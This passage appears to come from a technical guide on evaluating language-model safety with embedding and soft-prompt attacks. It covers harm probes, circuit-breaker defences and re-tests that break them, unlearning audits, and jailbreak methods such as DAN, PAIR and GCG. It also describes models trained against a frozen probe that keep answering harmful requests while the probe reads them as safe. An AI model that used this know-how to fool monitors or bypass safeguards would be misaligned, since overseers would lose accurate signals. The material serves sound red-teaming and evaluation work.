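| Optimised embeddings | 92.1% → 16.3% | 82% | 80.4% → 16.8% | 79% |

On both models, the probe caught a larger share of harmful replies under the embedding attack than without it. A catch rate measured without the attack would therefore have been wrong here too, this time by being too low. One possible reason for the difference is that the few requests a model answers without an attack tend to be borderline cases, which are harder to detect.

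The evaluator therefore has to measure the catch rate on attacked runs by having humans label a random sample of them, as with an output judge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the general point that correcting for error rates gives wrong results if those rates come from a sample drawn differently from the data being measured.

A small sample leaves the detector's catch rate $c$ uncertain. If the detector catches 20 of 40 harmful attacked runs, the 95% interval for $c$ is about 35% to 65%. With $A$ at 30% and $f$ at 1%, the corrected harm rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, even before allowing for uncertainty in $A$. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens here when $c$ is not much larger than $f$. A catch rate of 25%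 would give an impossible harm rate of 121%, a sign that at least one of the inputs is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals for corrected rates, which an evaluator can also use for an activation detector.

A result of zero detections should be interpreted with the same care. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that caught roughly 20% of the defects in conversations with customer-service agents and reported none in one dataset. The paper concludes that such a result cannot set an upper bound on the true defect rate without independent human labels. If the catch rate were reliably 20%, no flags in 200 runs would put the true harm rate below about 7.4% with 95% confidence. But if a soft prompt had reduced the catch rate to 2%, the true harm rate could be as high as 74%.

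An activation-based harm rate can't replace human labels, because its calibration depends on them. It is most useful for estimating harm across many runs of one attack when the evaluator can label only some of them, and for finding disagreements with the output judge that are worth checking.

### Training against a frozen probe

A model can also satisfy a detector without becoming safer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used harm probes as the main training signal for two models that readily answered harmful requests. One was a Llama 3 model whose refusal behaviour had been stripped out, and the other was an early Mistral model with no safety training. At each step, the model generated replies, the probe scored the activations at every reply token, and training adjusted the model's weights to lower the scores. For a single probe, the loss was

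$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(0,\, 1 + z_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the probe's score before any conversion to a probability, and a score above zero indicates harm. The loss reaches zero only when every token scores −1 or lower, well on the harmless side. A second term kept the model's behaviour on benign requests close to the original.

When the researchers kept the probe frozen, the loss fell to zero, but the average StrongREJECT score on 100 harmful requests stayed above 0.40. The activations had moved across the probe's boundary while the models continued to give harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful output fell substantially and the models kept most of their general ability. However, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses at the selected checkpoints. The models often reinterpreted the request as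 something harmless, gave an answer with no usable content or produced disrupted text.

This experiment shows that a model can produce harmful output while its activation score is low. If a developer trained a model against the same probe that an evaluator later used, the activation-based harm rate could be close to zero even though the model still answered harmful requests. The experiment changed the model's weights, whereas a soft prompt changes only the input, so the result doesn't show how often soft prompts mislead a probe. However, inputs optimised against a monitor can also defeat it.

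Linear probes fitted from scratch still separated harmful from benign replies in the models trained with updated probes. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. An evaluator should therefore fit a new detector for each version of a model and keep it out of the model's training.

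## Checking that a failed attack was strong enough

If a soft prompt gets a pancake recipe out of a model trained not to give one, then at least one input defeats the training. If the attack fails, there may be no such input, or the optimiser may have missed it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe an asymmetry in which an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. They examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven worked by making gradients useless to an attacker. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Most of these defences had only made the inputs that fooled the classifier harder to find by gradient descent, without removing them.

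### Worst-case robustness

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, define worst-case robustness by whether a permitted input with a bad result exists, not by whether a current attack can find it. For a soft-prompt test with $n$ requests and a perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$, it can be written as

$$R^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{no } P \in \mathcal{S} \text{ produces a harmful reply to request } i\right]$$

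No attack can try every $P$ in $\mathcal{S}$. The requests that survive an attack are therefore the ones that are truly safe plus the ones on which the attack missed something, so

$$R^* \le 1 - \mathrm{ASR}$$

as long as the judge is right about the successes. If an attack breaks 10 of 100 pancake requests, worst-case robustness is at most 90%. If a better attack then breaks 57, it is at most 43%, although the model hasn't changed. Neither result rules out a true value of zero.

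Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*).

A lower bound on $R^*$ requires a mathematical proof, called a certificate. Chen and colleagues obtained certificates for safety detectors by averaging a detector's output over many randomly altered copies of the text, which limits how far changing a few tokens can move the average. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the certificate covered about two substituted tokens on average. It does not cover soft prompts. The gap between the two bounds can be wide. Their best attack with a 20-token suffix still left measured robustness above 60% against some defences that randomise the input. They expected true robustness to be low, because 20 tokens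 are enough to change what a request means.

### How circuit breakers work

Circuit breaking, the defence from 2024 that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, is a good example of how far a measured rate can move. Its training uses one set of harmful texts and one set of ordinary conversations. For each harmful text, let $a$ be the original model's activation and $a'$ the activation of the model in training. The rerouting loss is

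$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max(0,\, \cos(a, a'))$$

and it reaches zero once the two activations are perpendicular. If $a$ is $(3, 4)$, then an $a'$ of $(4, 3)$ still has a cosine of 0.96, while $(4, -3)$ has a cosine of 0. For ordinary conversations, a retain loss $\lVert a - a' \rVert_2$ penalises any change. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both.

The training does not specify what the model should write instead of the harmful text, so it may refuse or become incoherent. The developers removed the harmful requests from many training examples, keeping only the harmful replies, to prevent the model's existing refusals from interfering with the training. They applied the loss at layers 10 and 20, and the procedure took 20 minutes on one GPU.

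*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* presents its defence as independent of any particular attack, because the defence targets the activations behind harmful output rather than the inputs that lead to it. The developers tested it against an embedding attack, meant to represent a worst-case attacker. The attack appended a soft prompt to the request, training the prompt to make the model begin its reply affirmatively. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral-7B and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama-3-8B.

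Two of the paper's own results suggest that its embedding attack was weak. The attack failed on about a fifth of the requests to the undefended Llama 3, even though nothing limited how far its vectors could move. On the defended Mistral, a text attack called PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 23.3% of the time, more often than the embedding attack, without using the weights. The comparison isn't exact, because PAIR can change the whole request while the embedding attack only added to it, but an attack that uses gradients and can move its vectors without limit should not normally do worse than rewording.

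### The re-test

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, had a similar reason for suspicion, since in other domains continuous attacks without limits should always succeed. They made three changes to the original code without tuning them, and kept its HarmBench judge.

The original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate, so they replaced ordinary gradient descent with signed gradient descent. They kept the same learning rate, although it produces steps of a different size in the signed version. They also started from a sentence asking for compliance instead of a row of identical meaningless tokens, which the models had often repeated after the target opening. They generated a reply after every five training steps, for a total of 20 per request, and counted the request as broken if the judge flagged any of the replies.

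| Attack on the defended models | Replies judged per request | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting text | 1 | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| New optimiser and starting text | 20 | 100% | 100% |

Both the attack and the counting rule change in the last row. Schwinn and Geisler describe the overall gain as more than 80%, but only about 42 points on each model come from better optimisation. The rest comes from judging 20 replies, and they do not report the original attack's score with 20 replies. They also report the new optimiser and the new starting text only together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The starting text is unlikely to account for most of the gain by itself, since human-written jailbreaks succeeded on only 6.8% of requests to the defended Mistral and none to the defended Llama 3.

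Judging all 20 replies is the right rule for measuring worst-case robustness, because each reply comes from a slightly different soft prompt and an attacker needs only one that works. But this rule can't show whether the defence helped, because attack success also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and an early Mistral model without circuit breakers. With one reply per request, even the improved attack succeeded less often on the defended models than the original attack had on the undefended ones (57.2% against 92.1%, and 51.7% against 80.4%). Circuit breaking seems to have made a single attempt less likely to succeed, without removing the inputs that succeed.

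Any-of-20 counting also gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake, so Schwinn and Geisler checked some of its verdicts by hand. Among 20 random generations, they found one that the judge had wrongly flagged, but other replies to the same request were harmful. Among 20 replies that the judge had marked harmless, three were harmful. They conclude that the judge probably did not inflate the success rate. The sample is small, and reading one flagged reply for every request would have tested the 100% figure more directly. Still, the errors they found don't suggest that the true rate was near the original 10% to 16%.

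Schwinn and Geisler thank the developers of circuit breakers for releasing their code and models and for helping with the re-test. The developers do not appear to have published a reply.

### Later re-tests

Later attacks on circuit breakers produced success rates from almost zero to 100%. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) used a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes and tried 200 of them on each request to a Llama 2 model with circuit breakers. The suffixes succeeded on none of 100 requests in one test and on 10 of the 520 AdvBench requests in another. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reached 100% on HarmBench, also with text prompts. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to propose better prompts, based on the score each prompt received, and checked the successes by hand. The models and requests differed, but someone who had seen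 only the suffix results would have overestimated the defence.

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) trained their own circuit-breaker models to compare with a new defence. Their attack changed the embeddings of the request itself over 500 steps, and they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the replies.

| Training | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety training only | 95.3% | 93.8% |
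| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 65.6% |
| New defence, adversarial version | 49.2% | 28.1% |

These rates come from an attack that the researchers deliberately weakened. At every step they set to zero any part of the gradient below a small threshold, and they say that without this restriction embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods". The table may still fairly rank the models by how much effort each takes to break, but it doesn't show that the new defence stops half of all embedding attacks on Gemma, even though the paper describes the attacker as having full control of the embedding space. The restriction could also favour some defences over others, since training that merely shrinks the gradients would push more of them below the threshold.

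### Signs of a weak attack

The loss curve is the easiest place to start. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, measure whether an attack stopped too early. Let $\hat{L}^{(t)}$ be the lowest loss found up to step $t$. After $n$ steps, they compute how much of the total improvement came in the last $k$:

$$D = \frac{|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-k)}|}{\max_t \hat{L}^{(t)} - \min_t \hat{L}^{(t)}}$$

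With $k = 10$, they treat a $D$ of 1% or more as a sign that the attack needed more steps. Suppose the loss on "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" starts at 3.9, and the best loss is 1.2 after 190 steps and 0.9 after 200. The last 10 steps account for 0.3 of the total drop of 3.0, so $D$ is 10% and the evaluator should keep training.

If the loss curve flattens at a high value, the optimiser is stuck, and the remedy is to try other starting points, step sizes or loss functions. If it flattens near zero and the replies are still harmless, the optimisation has worked and the problem is the objective. This happened with the circuit-breaker models that produced the target opening and then repeated a meaningless token. Easley and Farquhar trained towards the first 16 tokens of an actual harmful reply, which makes this problem less likely.

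The attack may also have found a working input during the run but not returned it. Pintor and colleagues found that widely used attack libraries returned the last input of a run even when an earlier one had worked, which they call a silent success. Saving soft prompts during training guards against this.

Results that vary widely with the random seed are another warning that an attack may be too weak. Chen and colleagues used text suffixes to attack Llama 3 behind a filter that blocks unnatural text, testing 50 requests. Their 100-step attack succeeded on 90%, 88% and 86% of requests with three seeds. A variant that used gradients to choose tokens succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4%. An evaluator who had seen only the 4% result would have reported a nearly unbreakable system, yet the full 500-step attack averaged 99.3%. Gradients are a poor guide to swapping tokens, so the variant's failure isn't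 evidence against using them to train soft prompts. But a soft prompt's success can depend just as heavily on its starting point. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least ten random starting points.

An attack's success rate should also rise with its budget. In their 2019 checklist, they advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate goes up, and checking that a looser norm bound never lowers it. With universal attacks, the evaluator should run this check on the training requests, because overfitting can hide the effect on new ones. For example, when Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues attacked Llama 2, using 20 vectors instead of 1 raised the final success rate on training requests but lowered it on unseen ones.

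A failed attack on an image model is especially suspicious if the attacker could change the image without limit, because they could have replaced a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. There is no similar guarantee that a handful of vectors can make a language model produce a given output, and Schwinn and Geisler concede that the finding may not carry over directly. An evaluator can test the optimiser separately by training the same number of vectors to make the model write a fixed, harmless sentence about soup. If that also fails, the attack is probably broken.

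It also helps to run the attack on a model with a known weakness. For the pancake model, this could be a copy fine-tuned to give recipes whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues did something similar with their GPT-2 cases.

Finally, the attack has to target the whole system. When Chen and colleagues optimised against Llama 3 but not the filter in front of it, success fell from 88.0% to 8.0%. As their developers acknowledge, the harm probes in the circuit-breaker paper have had only this easier kind of test, because the embedding attack did not optimise against them.

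Passing all these checks does not prove robustness. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise the habit of treating the five signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test, because gradients can mislead an attack without producing any of them. Pintor and colleagues caution that their own indicators aren't sufficient either, and compare them to software tests, which can find known bugs but can't show that a program has none.

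### Reporting budget and restarts

An evaluator who reports a failed attack should give the number of vectors, the step size, the number of steps, the starting texts, the number of restarts and the number of replies judged per restart. They should also explain how they chose these settings and which alternatives did worse. Plots of success against steps and against restarts let readers see whether success was still rising when the evaluator stopped.

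Results from several restarts or attacks should be combined request by request. Suppose three restarts break these pancake requests:

| Request | Restart 1 | Restart 2 | Restart 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | broken | – | – |
| Blueberry | broken | – | – |
| Buckwheat | – | broken | – |
| Potato | – | – | broken |

The best single restart succeeds on 50% of the requests, but the restarts together break all of them. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) shows that the gap between the best single rate and the combined rate can approach 100 percentage points. If each of 100 attacks breaks a different 1% of the requests, each looks like a failure on its own, even though together they break every request. Like any other any-of-$k$ rate, the combined rate needs a matching control.

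On the size of the compute budget, Carlini and colleagues remark that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Nasr and colleagues go further and argue that a defence should not count as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. Soft-prompt tests on small models use far less compute than that. At the 1.4 seconds per attack that Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues reported, 1,000 restarts on one request would take less than 25 minutes.

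## Checking what a successful attack shows about the model

A successful attack shows that some input makes the model produce a given output, but not that the content came from the model. A few trained vectors can encode a complete answer, so the model may only have reproduced what the attacker already had. The attack would then reveal little about what the safety training was suppressing.

Researchers have debated what a successful attack shows about a model, mainly when studying unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge instead of teaching the model to refuse.

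### Extracting supposedly deleted facts

Alongside their safety experiments, Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They used GPT-4 to write 55 questions and counted a question as answered if a reply contained the right keyword. The ordinary Llama 2 answered 19 (34.5%), and the unlearned model answered two (3.6%). They then trained soft prompts to make the unlearned model begin its replies with affirmative phrases that did not reveal the answers. The table shows the percentage of questions that the unlearned model answered under attack.

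| Attack | Text read from | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Last layer | 20.0 | 16.4 | 14.5 |
| Universal | Last layer | 25.5 | 25.5 | 16.4 |
| Individual | All layers | 25.5 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| Universal | All layers | 30.9 | 30.9 | 25.5 |

For the "all layers" rows, the researchers also converted the activations of earlier layers into text and counted a question as answered if any of the resulting texts contained the keyword. A universal soft prompt trained on a quarter of the questions did almost as well on the rest, at 28.6%.

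If the soft prompts had supplied the answers, longer ones should have done better because they can store more, and individual attacks should have beaten universal ones because each has only one answer to store. Instead, shorter prompts and universal attacks did better. Sampling 100 replies per question without a soft prompt produced 27.8% of the answers, so those could not have come from trained vectors. However, some may have been lucky guesses, and the ordinary Llama 2 had only one attempt at each question, so these figures don't show that the attack recovered nearly everything.

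Schwinn and colleagues ran a second experiment with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They taught Llama 2 these facts, applied two unlearning methods, and trained every soft prompt to make the model begin its reply with "Sure, the answer is". The attack raised the ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer, from 0.28 and 0.26 to between 0.49 and 0.54. This is weaker evidence because a wrong answer in the right form can score well. For example, "The author was born in Lisbon" and "The author was born in Taipei" share five of their six words. Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether affirmative openings made the model invent more answers, and their main results do not include a model that was never taught about the invented authors.

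### The same attack on models that never learned the facts

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison, but trained each soft prompt to produce the complete answer instead of just an affirmative opening. They reasoned that if unlearning had removed the facts, the attack should need more vectors on an unlearned model than on one that still contained them.

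They placed the vectors after the question and trained them for up to 3,000 steps. If the model still did not produce the answer, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. They repeated this five times for each TOFU question on Llama 2 and Llama 3, and tested seven unlearning methods. The table gives the average number of vectors needed.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never taught the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
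| Taught the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Taught, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

With up to 10,000 optimization steps, one or two vectors were enough to produce every answer. The Llama 2 result is easier to interpret because Llama 2 was released before TOFU, and a later model's training data could have included TOFU's invented authors.

Chen and colleagues compared every pair of models with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances:

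$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's average number of vectors, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ its number of observations. No difference was significant. The lowest p-value, 0.509, came from comparing Llama 2 before and after unlearning by a method that teaches refusals (averages of 2.95 and 3.40 vectors).

That is weak evidence that the models are equally easy to attack. The standard deviations, 3.35 and 3.20, are close to or larger than the averages. If the two groups were the same size, a p-value of 0.509 implies only about 46 observations in each, and a 95% interval for the difference from roughly −0.9 to 1.8 vectors. With ten times as many observations, the same difference would have had a p-value of about 0.04, so the test could have missed a small effect of unlearning.

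The main objection to the audit, which does not depend on the test, is that the attack made a model state facts it had never learned. A successful attack of this kind therefore cannot show that a model knows the facts it states.

Chen and colleagues then removed the question and trained soft prompts to make the model produce random strings, with each character drawn from 94 possibilities. A single vector could force 150 characters, and ten vectors over 400. (The paper's introduction gives these lengths in tokens, but its abstract and description of the experiment use characters.) At each length they found a working soft prompt for all five strings they tried, sometimes after restarting the training up to ten times. Such strings are almost certainly not in any training data, and their earlier characters don't help predict later ones, so the content must have come from the vectors.

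### How much a soft prompt can hold

Each embedding in these models has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, ten vectors hold

$$10 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 655{,}360 \text{ bits}$$

A character chosen at random from a set of 94 takes $\log_2 94 \approx 6.55$ bits to store, so 400 of them take about 2,600 bits. The vectors can store roughly 250 times as many.

A model can use only part of this room. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much by training one vector at a time to make a frozen model reproduce a text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could store 1,568 tokens from a book or 792 tokens of random words, at an accuracy of at least 99%. The book passages can be longer because the model predicts some of the words by itself. To separate the two contributions, Kuratov and colleagues compare how many bits the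 model needs to encode the text without the vector and with it:

$$C_H = H_{\text{LM}} - H_{\text{LM}+\text{vector}}$$

If encoding a pancake recipe with the model takes 600 bits without the vector and 20 with it, the vector has supplied 580 bits of information. For Llama-3.1-8B, this information gain averaged 4,866 bits on old books, 4,769 on fan fiction published after October 2024 and 4,541 on random words. The gain depended little on whether the model could have seen the text before.

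By this measure, around 7% of one vector's 65,536 bits are usable, which is still enough to encode 400 random characters. The limit Chen and colleagues reached with ten vectors probably reflects their computing budget, and they say it is not an upper bound. *Memory Tokens* (2025) also trained a single embedding to make a frozen model reproduce a chosen text. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) builds on a finding that two trained embeddings can encode hundreds of tokens, which a model then outputs in a single forward pass, without reading back its earlier output.

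### What the training target contains

If the soft prompt vectors are optimized only to produce an affirmative opening, the target contains no quantities for them to store. Correct and unusual quantities in the recipe the model then writes must therefore come from its weights, even if the vectors had enough capacity to hold them.

Chen and colleagues showed that an attack trained on the answer cannot audit unlearning, and they acknowledge that their attack requires knowing the target text. Their objection doesn't apply to the earlier experiments by Schwinn and colleagues, who trained on openings that didn't contain the answer. Nor does their result show that the unlearning methods work, since they note that most of them already fail when someone rephrases a question. Surveys still disagree about whether soft prompts can test unlearning. *SoK* (2025) repeats the conclusion that these attacks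 cannot reliably audit it, which is right when the training target contains the answer. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) presents soft prompting as a way to recover hidden knowledge, which is right when the target leaves the answer out.

Information can still leak in by other routes, such as when an evaluator uses an answer key to pick out a correct reply from many. If the model answers a question 20 times, guessing independently each time among four equally likely answers, at least one reply will be correct with probability $1 - 0.75^{20}$, or 99.7%.

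A second model can also be the source of the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined a text attack that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 multiple-choice biology questions. Storing the answers to 55% of the questions, at two bits each, takes about 1,430 bits. The attack's 100-token prefix, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, can hold about 1,500 bits. They conclude that the prefix might have contained the answers.

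But the attack trained the prefix on fewer than ten questions, whose answers total less than 20 bits, so the prefix could not have learned the other answers from them. Those answers more plausibly came from the original model, which still contains the biology knowledge, because the attack also rewards prefixes that bring the unlearned model's activations closer to the original's.

To test whether a prefix can inject knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, then optimised a prefix on that model using seven questions. Giving this prefix to the ordinary version of the model raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have transferred some of the memorised answers, or it may only have made the model better at multiple-choice questions. Optimising another prefix on the ordinary model with the same seven questions would help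 to distinguish between these explanations.

### Controls

Before claiming that harmful content came from the model, an evaluator should read the targets used to train the soft prompt. A target opening that names an ingredient or a quantity already contains part of the recipe. Using the same opening for every request, as Schwinn and colleagues did with TOFU, prevents this, because one short phrase cannot contain the answers to all the questions. The attack also shouldn't use a second model that knows the answers. The evaluator should score correctness against a reliable reference, since a fluent, confident recipe may be wrong.

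Held-out requests help show whether a universal soft prompt is merely supplying stored answers, because it cannot store answers to requests it was not trained on. A single vector can store a long passage, but that does not help the model predict a different one. In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby (2025) trained soft prompts to help models predict ordinary text of the kind they had been trained on, and even 64 vectors brought no improvement on unseen passages.

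Held-out answers, however, may still be guessable from the training examples. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained vectors to draw facts out of BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. They used a separate soft prompt for each type of fact, such as a person's place of birth, and tested it on people or things not used in training. Accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 31.1% for hand-written prompts. But trained vectors also produced some correct answers from a copy of BERT that had random weights and so had learned no facts. They did this mostly by making it give the most common answer. For one type of fact, the continent on which a place lies, 72% of the answers were "Antarctica".

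Zhong and colleagues then separated out the facts that simple classifiers or BERT models with randomised weights could learn to predict from the training examples. The trained vectors beat the hand-written prompts by 34 points on these easy facts, but by only 9 points on the remaining hard ones (33.0% against 24.3%). Reporting the two groups separately gives a much better idea of what factual information the model contained.

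Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built this precaution into a test of unlearning. They gave an attacker some of the removed facts and measured the recovery of others that nobody could guess from them. Fine-tuning on the first set recovered 88% of the models' original accuracy on the others. This is good evidence that current unlearning methods had left much of the information in place, but it doesn't test soft prompts directly, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

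The most direct control is to run the same attack on a model that lacks the knowledge. Such a model seldom exists for harmful requests, but an evaluator can set up the comparison with invented facts. Suppose the evaluator teaches one copy of a model 100 invented pancake recipes, leaves a second copy untaught, and trains both to refuse pancake requests. If the attack then draws the right quantities for 60 recipes from the taught copy and for five from the untaught copy, most of the 60 came from the weights. If it draws 60 from both, the attack or the scoring supplied them. A test of unlearning on invented recipes could make an unlearning method look better than it is, because Deeb and Roger's results suggest that models may lose facts learned in a late round of fine-tuning more easily than facts from pretraining.

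The control model will rarely score zero. In *Nullify* (2026), six kinds of text attack extracted the removed answers from the original model in 39.1% of cases on average, and from a model retrained without those facts in 9.5%. The retrained model's rate was 21.0% with fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice prompts, so a score of 20% on such prompts doesn't show that an unlearned model remembers anything.

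Comparing an unlearned model with one that never learned the facts can also expose knowledge that an audit would otherwise miss. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), unlearned models seemed adequate when tested with the phrasings used during unlearning, but with new phrasings they still predicted the removed facts better than a model that had never learned them. This comparison needs no trained vectors, so there are none that could have supplied the facts.

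Measured accuracy also depends on the question format. Under the text attack, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy when the model chose a letter, but only 26.3% when it wrote out its answers. An attack may help the model choose the right letter without making it able to explain anything, so a test of harmful knowledge should include written answers.

Evaluators can use nonsense targets to measure how much text a particular attack could carry. They train the same number of vectors as in the attack, for the same number of steps, to produce random strings of increasing length. If the vectors can force only five random characters, the attack is unlikely to contain a recipe. Brief attacks may well be this limited. Schwinn and colleagues took 200 small steps in their safety experiments, whereas Chen and colleagues allowed up to 3,000 steps per vector for their random strings. If the vectors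 can force 150 characters, the attack has room for a short answer, and evaluators need the other controls to determine whether it contains one.

Shortening a soft prompt reduces how much information it can carry, but even one vector can carry a lot. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. For a soft prompt, it would be more realistic to base this budget on the longest random string the prompt can force the model to output than on the prompt's raw number of bits.

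### The number of vectors as a measure of distance

Nordby proposes using the length of the soft prompt as a measurement. The idea is that a behaviour close to what a model does anyway should need few vectors, and a remote one should need many. For a model $M$, a set of task examples $D$ and a loss threshold $T$, the conditional distance is the smallest number of vectors that brings the loss down to the threshold:

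$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{n : L(M, D, n) \le T\}$$

Where there is no natural threshold, Nordby looks for the point of saturation, beyond which another vector improves the loss by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$S(M, D) = \min\{n : L(M, D, n) - L(M, D, n+1) \le \epsilon\}$$

(The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, which would make almost any improvement count as saturation.)

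Nordby tested the idea on small models from the Pythia family. These are the losses for the model with 160 million parameters, measured on examples not used in training:

| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one token | 23.5 | 0.177 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Find a path across a grid | 3.80 | 1.08 | 0.673 | 0.593 | 0.611 | – |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 0.910 |

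Among the lengths tested, the distance at a threshold of 1.0 is one vector for repetition, four for pathfinding and 256 for chess. The chess loss at 256 vectors was 0.944. Even with the best chess prompt, the model had difficulty producing legal moves, so Nordby suspects that the prompt was combining fragments of the model's machinery, such as the format of a move, rather than eliciting a real ability to play.

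The experiment closest to a test of safety training used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Nordby trained soft prompts to make its chat version predict web text as well as the version without chat training. Without soft prompts, the chat version's loss was 0.025 higher than the other version's. With a 64-vector soft prompt on each version, the gap was 0.009. The chat version kept some conversational habits but became more willing to go along with questionable requests.

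Chen and colleagues' results are a problem for this measure if the behaviour is a single answer. Llama 2 needed 3.07 vectors for facts it had never seen and 2.95 for facts it had learned, so the count did not reflect whether a fact was new to the model. One vector could also force the model to output 150 random characters, which on Nordby's reading would mean that gibberish comes naturally to it. However, Nordby measures loss on unseen examples, and a soft prompt can't lower that loss by memorising one answer. The measure therefore makes more sense for universal attacks than for individual ones.

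Even then, the number of vectors needed depends on more than the behaviour. When Chen and colleagues allowed more training steps, it fell from about three to one or two. In their Harry Potter experiment, the average ranged from 4.12 to 6.50 on the same unlearned model, depending on how they formatted the prompt. Nordby could not train most of the soft prompts to convergence, and in some cases 64 vectors did worse than 16.

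Comparing models by the number of vectors an attack needs is also difficult, because the amount of information a vector can carry varies between models. In the random-word tests by Kuratov and colleagues, one vector supplied about 500 bits to the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 4,541 to Llama-3.1-8B. Nordby found that larger models tended to need fewer vectors, which may mean that the behaviours took less information to elicit or that each vector carried more. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) addresses a related question about fine-tuning, whether it draws out an existing ability or teaches a new one, and measures in bits the information that training adds.

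The number of vectors an attack needs may also be too coarse a measure for tests of refusal. Schwinn and colleagues found that a single universal vector made Llama 2 comply with most unseen requests, and one is the lowest possible count. Two models that both fail at one vector may still differ in how many training steps the attack takes or how far the vector has to move.

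## Comparison with text jailbreaks

A text jailbreak is an adversarial prompt made of real tokens. Anyone with a chat window can use one, so unlike soft prompts, text jailbreaks show what users could do to a deployed model.

### How people and programs find jailbreaks

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) counts these as black-box attacks, because the writer only has to try a prompt, read the reply and adjust the prompt. One well-known family of prompts, called DAN for "Do Anything Now", pressures the model to ignore its safety instructions. A handwritten jailbreak for the model that refuses to give pancake recipes might ask for a scene in which a chef talks an apprentice through making breakfast.

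*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which uses a second language model to write the jailbreak prompts. This attacker model is given a goal and one of three strategies: role-play, logical argument or appeals to authority. The attacker writes a prompt, the target model replies and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a new prompt. The standard setting runs 30 of these conversations for up to three rounds each, so a request gets at most 90 prompts.

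GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the search method that Zou and colleagues introduced, builds a suffix of 20 tokens. At each step it uses the gradient to list the 256 most promising replacements for every token in the suffix. It then draws 512 single-token swaps at random from these lists, runs the model on all of them and keeps the best. Over 500 steps, it tests 256,000 prompts.

AutoDAN starts from DAN-style prompts and evolves them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the prompts and keeps those that score best. According to *LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025), AutoDAN's prompts remain fluent because it changes whole sentences and paragraphs, whereas GCG changes single tokens.

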